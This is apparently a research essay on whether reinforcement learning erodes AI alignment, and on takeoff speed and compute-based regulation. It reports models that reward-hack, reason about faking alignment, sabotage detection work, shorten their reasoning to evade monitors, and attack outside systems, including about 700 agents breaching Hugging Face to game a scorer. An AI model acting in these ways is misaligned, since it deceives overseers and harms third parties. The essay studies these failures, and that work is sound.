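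Emergent misalignment is evidence that associations from pretraining still governed behaviour after the post-training used at the time, and the argument of Byrnes's critics depends on this. The same associations can also do harm. If kindness and honesty go together in human writing, a little training in one may spread to the other, but a little training in carelessness may also spread to other bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment. Betley's team trained its models by imitation, so its experiment doesn't show whether RL has the same effect.

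### Cheating during reinforcement learning

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested that in November 2025. They studied reward hacking (also called specification gaming). They gave a pretrained model extra documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew a model could cheat on.

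The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF afterwards made it behave well in chat-like tests, but not in tests where it acted as an agent.

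They then repeated the RL with a prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. The amount of RL and the behaviour it rewarded were much the same, so neither alone can explain the difference. It seems to have also mattered what the rewarded behaviour implied about the model's character. This counts against the simplest version of the second claim, in which each additional unit of RL erodes good behaviour by a fixed amount.

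The study can't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers taught the model about the cheats and chose tasks where they would work. It also doesn't show what happens after far more RL. On the persona account, telling the model that cheating is acceptable works only while the model still interprets its training through associations from human text, so it could stop working if those associations fade.

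RL may also make misbehaviour harder to measure. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on an experimental RL run. During the run, the share of responses in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found causal evidence that this awareness reduces misbehaviour during tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. The rise in suspicion from 2% to 20.6% would lower its measured rate of misbehaviour from 9.8% to 7.9%, even though its behaviour outside tests was the same. This distortion is small, but it grows as awareness rises. The Apollo figure comes from a single run and counts only suspicions that the model wrote down. The rise also needn't mean that RL had changed the model's goals, because models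 become more capable during RL, and more capable models are better at spotting artificial situations.

### Can people still read the reasoning?

A model's written reasoning is one of the few ways to tell a well-meant mistake from a deliberate one. In mid-2025, researchers from many organisations argued in a joint paper that it was valuable for this purpose but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled when GPT-6 Astra came out. They argued that a transformer has to write down intermediate steps to solve hard problems, and that it writes them in human language because it learned from human language. RL that rewards only the final answer gives the model no reason to keep those steps readable. Training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning could do more harm by teaching the model to leave out the incriminating parts.

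The first large decline in monitorability that a developer has documented came in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially less useful to monitors than earlier models' reasoning. OpenAI measured how much misbehaviour other AI models caught when they acted as monitors. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating. When told that a monitor was reading, it sometimes shortened its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape a monitor that saw only the reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that monitorability was also lower at most output lengths for monitors that saw the full context, including the model's actions.

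Astra can also control the content of its written reasoning far better than Sol can. It scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this ability, compared with 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast. Astra also needs written reasoning less. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage without any written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its real reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The danger may therefore be limited to misbehaviour simple enough to carry out without written reasoning.

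RL is one possible cause of Astra's increased control over its reasoning. That control rose especially during RL, which OpenAI hadn't seen in previous models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and it is investigating what else could have caused the rise.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a form of the latent reasoning that the large open models had so far avoided. Forkast attributes Astra's less legible reasoning to this design. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the difference in control.

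An architecture that stays the same throughout an RL run can't by itself explain a rise during the run. But loops could explain why Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that this ability goes together with control over the reasoning. RL might also have trained the model to use the loops in a way that an ordinary transformer wouldn't allow. Giving the same RL to two networks, one with loops and one without, would separate these explanations. Several of the experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies may take the technique further.

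### Better behaviour after more training

In OpenAI's tests, later models mostly behave better than earlier ones. Unless developers used less RL on the later models, this is evidence that RL does not simply make behaviour worse.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way round an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
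| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Reasoning showed awareness of a test, same coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

OpenAI built the first test after it had finished training Astra, and it had not trained Astra on traps like those in the second. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to work at every stage, from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in RL. The company doesn't disclose how much RL either model received, so the comparison shows that a newer model can behave better, but not that it did so despite more RL.

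The serious flags are weaker evidence than the first two rows, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour partly by reading the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. Nobody has measured these detection rates on the coding tasks, but a fall that large seems unlikely because most of the flagged behaviour shows up in actions. Awareness of the test doesn't explain the improvement either, at least where the model mentions it, since Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such awareness.

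Outside testers were more cautious. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task, against 36% for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, both because of this awareness and because it had only three days for testing.

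Astra behaved worse than Sol in an AI Security Institute test that simulated difficult security tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Pre-release Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an unrequested attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, The Next Web reported in September. Clearer instructions made attacks much rarer. In the version of the test that OpenAI's system card describes, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. Astra often wrote that it might be in a simulation, so it could behave differently against real targets.

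A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives better evidence that developers can repair bad behaviour. Claude worked as an automated researcher on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests, by designing and testing changes to post-training. Anthropic reports that Claude found a fix for all ten without reducing the models' abilities. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers' methods closed 20%. If a model had started at 60% honest answers, Claude's methods would have raised that to 94%, and the human researchers' methods to 68%.

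The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen, in simulated conversations, and on models more than four times as large as those used to develop them. This counts against the idea that damage from training is permanent. However, Claude had a benchmark for each failure and could measure its progress. It would be much harder to find a remedy this way for a failure that appears only when a model is confident nobody is testing it, because the researcher would have no score to improve.

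In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. In a later assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause. It did find that what it calls biased reasoning had declined over successive production models, and it hypothesises that updated environments for RL and alignment training were responsible. If that is right, more RL of the right kind made the models better. But Anthropic also acknowledged that testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

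That admission also limits what we can infer from low ratings of misalignment risk, such as those in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. These ratings depend on a model's apparent motives, its abilities and the safeguards around it. A model could be rated low-risk because it has good motives, because it isn't capable of much harm, or because the tests missed something.

### The Hugging Face incident

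In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark of difficult security tasks. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers, including Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, whose views on AI risk appeared in the previous section. Two of the three came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research.

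METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked a real company mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily to search for answers. A fault in the benchmark had given many of the agents impossible tasks. Within hours they had found a way to produce the expected answers anyway, but they assumed the scorer would check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

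The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and because they tended to help their peers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Their efforts to disguise what they had done were aimed at the scorer.

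One would expect the agents' obsession with the scorer if RL had taught them to pursue reward by any means that pass the check. That explains less well why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which looks more like the loyalty in human stories about teams. But some of those agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose.

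The case can't show how much of this came from RL, because several other causes were present at the same time:

- The agents were capable enough to break into a well-defended company. A weaker model with the same motives would have failed, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.
- The isolation was faulty. With better containment, the same agents would have done no damage outside OpenAI.
- Impossible tasks left cheating as the only way to get a passing score.
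- One agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others. Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it.

The main model involved was also unusual. It was an internal OpenAI model that the company calls "highly persistent", and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Persistence, which RL could well have increased, might therefore have been decisive. To know, we would need to compare how many agents of each kind could have taken part. METR couldn't run its own tests on the internal model, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

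OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If agents that used them earned more reward, RL would have reinforced the habit, and the July attack would be partly the result of training in a faulty environment. If the boards made no difference to reward, there must be some other explanation. Developers have the training records to find out. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed questions for future investigations, including whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular RL runs. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

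### An experiment to isolate the effect of RL

In a better test, researchers would copy one base model and vary only the later training. Half the copies would get a short extra stage of training on documents about well-behaved AI, which Tice and colleagues found was enough to produce most of the effect. Researchers would then give different copies no RL, a small amount, or up to a hundred times that amount. At each level of RL above zero, some copies would train on tasks with sound checks and others on the same tasks with checks that a model can cheat.

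RL also makes models more capable, so the experiment needs another group of copies, trained to imitate correct, honest solutions until they match the RL-trained copies on ordinary tests of ability. Equal numbers of copies from each group would then work in the same sealed environment on a mix of possible and impossible tasks, with mock targets in place of real companies. Graders would score the agents' actions without relying on their written reasons.

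If Byrnes is right, $\rho$ should fall towards zero as RL increases, even when the checks are sound. If the persona account is right, $\rho$ should stay high when the checks are sound and fall mainly where training rewards cheating. If the copies trained by imitation misbehaved as often as equally capable copies trained by RL, capability or the environment would explain the misbehaviour better than RL.

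Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or roughly $40,000 at $2 an hour, but the models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools. Running the full experiment on a frontier model would be very expensive. A company could run a cheaper version by taking the intermediate copies it saves during an RL run and testing each one in a sealed replica of the July environment. That would show how misbehaviour changed as RL continued, but not how much of the change was due to the model becoming more capable.

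## Takeoff speed, testing and regulation if little compute is needed

An experiment like that takes months and needs a model useful enough to be worth testing. Byrnes expects a new training method to give testers neither the time nor a useful early model. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that a small group with few chips, in a world much like today's, will start a very sharp takeoff (the passage from AI of modest ability to AI far beyond human ability). He says most safety researchers consider this picture extremely unlikely or already refuted, but if he is right, regulators and testers are watching for the wrong signs.

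### Byrnes's chain of reasoning

Byrnes guesses that an AI as able and as fast as a person would need about one consumer gaming GPU, both to run and to train from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. He bases this guess on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and says he won't defend it in that essay. He argues only for the weaker claim that different learning algorithms turn compute into performance at different rates, so today's scaling curves are weak evidence about a very different algorithm. That claim allows for a method that needs little compute but doesn't make one likely.

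Byrnes then claims that getting from a method's first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress in language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes's number is a guess, but he gives reasons for expecting the step to be small. One, covered earlier, is that without imitation, most of the work goes into reaching human-level understanding at all. He adds that developers would have obvious ways to improve a human-level system, such as adding artificial neurons, running it faster, and having copies share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

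He says a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the method do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence throughout hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. His failure to think of one is only weak evidence that none exists, because people often discover a project's bottleneck only when they reach it.

The estimated thirty person-years of research would take fifteen people two years, or a hundred people less than four months if they could divide up the work. Byrnes expects takeoff to last between zero and two years. Zero is possible because a single training run might start with a system too weak for anyone to notice and end with superintelligence. He expects such runs to take a couple of weeks on something like ten H100 chips, since researchers would have made the method fast while it was still obscure.

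None of this requires an AI that improves itself. Byrnes refers to a qualitative formula from Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort spent improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AIs doing research will increase optimisation power even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low after the change of method, so a constant number of human researchers would be enough for a fast takeoff.

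He also expects little or no deployment before superintelligence, even inside the company. He argues that a cheap project has no urgent need for revenue, and that its engineers would do better to improve the current version than to prepare it for customers. These arguments are reasonable if takeoff takes months, but they depend on the earlier guesses. If the method needed a large cluster, investors would want a product, and the public would see weaker versions first.

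### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt expects this. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that researchers will have a worse version of the method before they have a good one, and that the method will first become useful at massive scale. He expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The owners of such clusters are mostly the large laboratories, so on this view they would probably automate that research first.

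Byrnes's main precedent is AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to become strongly superhuman. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised AlphaZero's playing strength by 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured on the spread of human players. If a tenfold increase is worth $s$ standard deviations, then a gain of $d$ takes

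$$10^{d/s}$$

times as much compute. Greenblatt puts a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above it, a distance of 5.5, and estimates that crossing it would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. At that rate the same distance would take about 38,000 times as much.

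How much that would slow anyone down depends on the starting cost. If the first human-level run cost $200,000, a run 300 times as large would cost $60 million, which a start-up with such a result could raise quickly. A run 38,000 times as large would cost $7.6 billion. Byrnes's small group could therefore reach superintelligence only if the method started out cheap and improved steeply with compute, or if better algorithms reduced the compute needed.

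Greenblatt also expects developers to include imitation in any new method, because it would make their systems useful earlier and at a lower level of ability. Byrnes replies that if a module in someone's brain made her repeat whatever she had heard another person say in the same situation, it would probably hinder her understanding. He concludes that a method that includes imitation would do no better than language models. But the module is a crude way to use human data. AlphaGo started from human games and still beat Lee Sedol, and developers who can sell an intermediate system have a strong reason to start with human data too.

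Byrnes suggests that language models are like the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and that the new method will overtake them as AlphaGo overtook those programs. Greenblatt points out that, in that case, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, so superintelligence would not arrive in a world much like today's.

Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps at once, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many separately useful parts, perhaps twenty. On this view, researchers who had found only some of the parts might have an AGI that was very expensive or no better than an unskilled worker. Byrnes replied that a partial algorithm could exist for years without doing anything language models can't already do. That is fair, since a part that helps an animal may not be commercially useful, but it doesn't show that researchers would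 find the last few parts quickly.

The single gaming GPU may also have too little memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. If each corresponds to one parameter and takes one byte, the network needs 100 terabytes, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes. The ten H100s that Byrnes expects researchers to use have 800 gigabytes in total. But nobody knows how many parameters could replace a synapse, and even the full 100 terabytes would fit on 1,250 H100s, not many more than the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3, before counting the extra memory that training needs. So memory limits could stop someone working in a basement, but not necessarily a university consortium or a modest start-up.

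Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the extreme scenario, in which a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. He calls this estimate unstable and would raise it slightly out of respect for people who disagree. The scenario is narrower than Byrnes's prediction, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress will happen before AI can fully automate AI research.

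He counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for a slower takeoff, at odds of about two to one, because people who expected a gradual takeoff predicted such spending and people who expected a sudden one didn't. Evidence of that strength would lower someone's confidence in a sudden takeoff from 50% to 33%, but only from 90% to 82%.

### Alexander's continuous trend

Scott Alexander expects a new method to barely change the trend in AI progress. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that new methods have mattered in the past because they let scaling continue after adding compute to an old method stopped improving results. After a stall, he expects progress to resume from where it left off, "going at the same rate".

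The move from LSTMs to transformers supports his view. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, so there was no moment when a transformer trained with little compute suddenly outclassed everything else. But that history is better evidence about a new architecture than about a method that learns without human data.

Alexander also says that laboratories can quickly give a promising method enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. This could make progress jump above the old trend. Suppose a new method matches the best language models with a thousandth of their compute, and a laboratory then gives it all the compute it had been using for them. Progress would stay on the old trend only if the method gained little from the extra compute, or if the laboratory increased the compute gradually. Alexander's account fits best if a new method starts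 out about as efficient as the one it replaces.

### What the compute thresholds would miss

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models deserve special attention. Under the EU AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore counts as a model with systemic risk, if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). A lower figure, $10^{23}$, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, though *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that models below it can still qualify.

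California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York has since adopted the same two figures in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, also uses both. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that a developer must pass the $500 million revenue test and also be working on a model above $10^{26}$ operations.

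In 2025 a commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations of computation, and that this much computing would cost about $200,000. He expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. The table compares a training run of that size with others. The rows for H100s assume two weeks at a full speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip, which real training doesn't reach.

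| Training run | Operations | Compared with $10^{23}$ | Compared with $10^{25}$ (EU) | Compared with $10^{26}$ (three US states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten H100s | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 8 times below | 830 times below | 8,300 times below |
| A thousandth of GPT-4 | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | 5 times below | 500 times below | 5,000 times below |
| One estimate of a human lifetime | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 3 times above | 33 times below | 330 times below |
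| 1,250 H100s | $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 15 times above | 7 times below | 66 times below |
| GPT-4 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ | 200 times above | 2 times above | 5 times below |

The thresholds would therefore miss a human-level system even if Byrnes's compute estimate were too low by a factor of ten or more. They would also fail in a slow takeoff. A method that needed little compute but took ten years to mature would stay below them, though regulators would have time to notice and respond. Conversely, if a new method arrived suddenly but needed a giant cluster, its developers would at least be on the regulators' lists.

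Ordinary algorithmic progress also makes the thresholds less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then in about three and a half years a training run of $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations will match a run of $10^{25}$ today. Small runs may gain less, because many past improvements work best at scale.

Lawmakers have partly allowed for this. The European Commission can change its thresholds in response to better algorithms, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions each year. But somebody has to see evidence of a more efficient method first, and in Byrnes's scenario that evidence appears shortly before superintelligence, if at all.

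Lower thresholds would apply to many more people. At the commenter's price, $10^{23}$ operations cost about $67,000. Byrnes thinks that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, so knowing what every giant data centre was running would help governments only marginally. One reader added that limits on compute could even lead to a new method sooner, because laboratories that can't build larger models have more reason to look for efficient ones.

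### Testing a system that keeps learning

Tests before release are useful because developers freeze the weights, so customers will use the same network that was tested. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all of 1,000 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.3% under the conditions of the test, and every copy with the same weights starts out with the same limitation. The result can still mislead, because better supporting software can raise a model's score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But testers can at least repeat the test with such software.

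If a system keeps learning, its weights on the next day depend on what happened to it today:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \Delta(\theta_t, e_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of weights on day $t$, $e_t$ is that day's experience, and $\Delta$ is the change the learning procedure makes. A test before release measures the behaviour of $\theta_0$, but nobody can test $\theta_{180}$ in advance, because the experiences that will produce it haven't happened yet.

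Suppose the system succeeds at the dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts on average. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 test attempts will all fail. If the odds of success then double every week on the job, the success rate after ten weeks is about 51%, so a test that was accurate when it was run would by then be badly wrong. Byrnes makes the same point about capability tests, since an AI might not understand something when people test it but figure it out later. Copies that work for different customers would also become less alike, so test results for one would be less and less reliable as a guide to the others.

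This problem doesn't depend on Byrnes's guesses about compute or speed. It would arise for an ordinary language model with continual learning, which is only degree 2 on the scale in the opening section.

Developers could collect what the copies learn, build one updated model a month, and test it before it replaces the old one. The weights would again stay fixed between updates, but customers would wait weeks for the model to learn from a mistake. With daily updates, outside testers would have less time than the three days Apollo had for GPT-6 Astra. Developers could also test the learning procedure itself by putting copies through months of simulated work and measuring how they change. The results would hold only if real work taught the system much the same things as the simulation.

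The state laws weren't written with nightly updates in mind. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers in Illinois must publish a report before they deploy a "new or substantially modified" frontier model. A developer that updates its model every night would have to publish 365 reports a year if each update counted as a substantial modification, but if none did, the original report may no longer match the system in use.

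The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's threshold includes compute from later fine-tuning and modifications, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes the same rule in New York. A system that learned continuously on ten H100s would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Ten thousand such systems that pooled their learning would reach it in about twelve days, if regulators added their compute together. Cumulative counting could therefore apply to a large fleet soon after release, but not to the small project that produced it.

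### Rules that don't depend on compute

The European Commission can already designate a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Under Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, it must consider, among other things, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and whether the model handles text, images or both. A powerful system that learned from little data might look unremarkable on several of these. More importantly, the Commission has to know that the model exists, and the scientists can't raise an alert about a model that nobody has released or described.

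New York's original law of 2025, which the state has since replaced, also covered some smaller models. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a clause for models that developers had distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The clause would not have covered a model trained from random weights, because such a model isn't distilled from anything. California's lawmakers narrowed their bill to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold, and an analysis for the California State Assembly lists this among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents.

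A revenue test without a compute test would apply to companies rather than to individual models. It would work fairly well if Greenblatt is right and a large laboratory adopts the new method first, because the laboratory would have the same duties however few chips it used. It would not cover a university group, or a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing.

Audits can reveal a change of method that a company hasn't announced. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Illinois requires independent audits every year, unlike California and New York. The Illinois law also requires large developers to address the risks of using frontier models internally, which matters if Byrnes is right that the new AI won't be released. But both duties apply only to companies above the revenue and compute thresholds, and a takeoff of a few months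 could begin and end between two audits.

In reply to Byrnes, a volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, proposed a much broader rule. It would ban attempts to build increasingly capable and general AI by any method, unless the developer had a robust safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. This rule would not need a compute threshold, but an inspector would have to recognise a dangerous project while it was still producing toy results. The volunteer accepted that controlling research would be much harder than controlling the largest companies, which he would regulate first.

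Byrnes thinks governments have almost no chance of stopping researchers from experimenting with small models and publishing the results. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway before the courts struck the restrictions down. Developers could choose to slow down, but he thinks that would take excellent secrecy and a group far enough ahead to use its lead for testing. Even then, he thinks they would gain months at best. He would rather have researchers work out alignment methods and procedures for testing in a sealed environment now, while the new method still looks irrelevant. This would be difficult because they would have to design those procedures for a learning algorithm nobody has seen.

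## How much evidence from today's models carries over to other methods

Nearly all the experimental evidence about how advanced AI might behave comes from language models, because nobody can run experiments on a learning algorithm that doesn't exist yet. Safety researchers disagree about how far this evidence applies to other kinds of AI.

### Ruthenis's argument

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, took the most sceptical position in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (December 2023). He started from people, the only generally intelligent systems anyone has seen. People plan, deceive each other and fight bitterly over small differences in values, and more intelligent people tend to be better at getting what they want. He worried about an artificial system that could do all this better than any human. He accepted the optimists' argument that ordinary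 language-model training would never produce such hidden planning. The optimists took this to mean that AGI would be safe, but he concluded that language models weren't on the way to AGI.

On this view, the same limit that will always keep language models from founding a new science also makes them harmless, and a model a thousand times larger would still be safe. But the laboratories want AGI, so they will look for a change that removes the limit, and that change will remove the safety too. Ruthenis imagines a researcher who has correctly concluded that language models are safe and then finds a small improvement to the architecture. The researcher still thinks of the result as a slightly modified language model, and never checks whether the old argument for safety applies to it.

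Events since 2023 have made the claim about scale hard to defend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made plans, tried to disguise their cheating and broke into a real company. Ruthenis could reply that a model trained with so much RL is no longer what he meant by a language model. In the original discussion, he said that a more complex arrangement capable of such things wouldn't count as "just an LLM". But then the current training pipeline may already include the dangerous tweak, and today's models would be relevant evidence.

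More recently, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result "conceptually stale" and said language models are still inept at conceptually novel work. If he is right, these models still lack something that AGI would have.

His claim that language models are safe was about world-ending accidents, and their everyday behavior is less reassuring. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. If evidence from today's models doesn't carry over to other methods, that applies to this evidence of misbehavior as well as to the reassuring evidence.

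### Replies to Ruthenis

One commenter replied that useful AI could have needed strong goals of its own. People get animals to do things mostly by offering them treats, and a system as useful as GPT-4 might also have had to be offered something it wanted. Instead, language models will summarise a novel without apparently wanting anything in return. The commenter thought this evidence multiplied the odds that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goals by between 1.5 and 2, which would raise a 50% confidence to between 60% and 67%.

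Ruthenis answered with an analogy in which a tribe adopts a stray puppy from a technologically advanced city, and the puppy grows up loyal. The puppy's loyalty is no evidence about whether the city's rulers plan to seize the tribe's land. The commenter pointed out that puppies can't do intellectual work, while language models already do some of what people want from AGI. The analogy works only if language models and AGI have as little in common as puppies and rulers, which is the point in dispute.

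Another commenter argued that an analogy needs a shared cause. An analog computer can simulate a spring, for example, because similar equations govern both. Ruthenis reasons from people to AGI, so the commenter said he has to identify the mechanism they share. The commenter added that someone else could start from the fact that people mostly care about each other and reach the opposite conclusion. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not be the most accurate and that current training provides some information about how RL and gradient descent shape a system. But he still held that AGI need not share the limits of today's algorithms.

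A later review of his essay accepted that last point but found the rest overstated, partly because a model that learns to predict the decisions of agents might become an agent itself. The reviewer also gave a better reason to doubt reassuring evidence. Catastrophe becomes likely when three conditions hold together:

- The AI's goal is too complex for developers to specify correctly.
- The AI has to act in situations that developers can't simulate well, and where a mistake could be catastrophic.
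- The task requires an AI capable enough to make such a mistake.

The reviewer thought that no existing system met all three conditions, and that the theories that predict catastrophe under those conditions also predict roughly the good behaviour seen so far. Suppose an optimistic theory gives a 90% chance of well-behaved chatbots and a pessimistic one gives 85%. Seeing well-behaved chatbots then raises confidence in the optimistic theory from 50% to only about 51%.

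Byrnes makes a narrower objection than Ruthenis. He rejects the step from "current systems have property X" to "AGI will have something close to X" when X depends on something that current systems lack. He compares this to bad science fiction in which an intelligent machine can't understand emotion and breaks down when it hears a paradox, because the writers assumed it would follow strict logic like other programs and forgot that it was intelligent.

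For example, if AGI has to keep learning on the job, it won't have the fixed weights of today's models. But much of the evidence still applies if Byrnes's objection is right, including evidence that RL exploits flawed rewards. He also doesn't rule out that the first AI capable of a takeover will be a language model. The person he was debating replied that researchers can make more progress by reasoning from a premise that is probably true than by avoiding every premise that might be false.

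### Planning as if the method will last

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. Shah and colleagues consider this the most plausible route to highly capable AI, and they think nobody can plan effective protections without some idea of how developers will build it. They also want protections that a company could put in place at any time, in case AGI arrives soon.

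The assumption would be false if the current method stopped producing more capable AI or if another method replaced it. They argue against the first possibility on the grounds that increases in computation and data and improvements in algorithms have driven progress so far, can plausibly continue at historical rates until about 2030, and should keep producing more capable AI. They cite a study that found a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030.

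They argue that another method is unlikely to displace the current one, because the current one has a head start in money, equipment and trained staff, and its continued progress weakens the incentive to look for alternatives. They also know of no alternative that comes close to matching it. They concede that the rising cost of frontier training makes a cheaper method more attractive, but they expect most research money to stay with the current one.

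Their paradigm is much broader than language models. It includes any approach that uses learning and search to turn growing amounts of computation and data into ability, and AlphaGo is one of their examples. It excludes systems that hardly learn and simulated copies of human brains. AlphaZero, at degree 3 on the scale in the opening section, therefore falls inside it, and Byrnes's brain-like AGI probably would too. This breadth makes the assumption more likely to be true but less informative. The assumption justifies research on how to oversee systems that learn, but not the expectation that those systems will reason in readable English or have absorbed human ideas about helpfulness.

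If progress with the current method stalls, Shah and colleagues expect much of their research to become less relevant, but they also expect less danger because AI progress would be very slow. If another method replaces it, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. They may underestimate the danger in the first case. By their own argument, progress with the current method discourages investment in alternatives, so a stall would encourage that investment and make the second case more likely.

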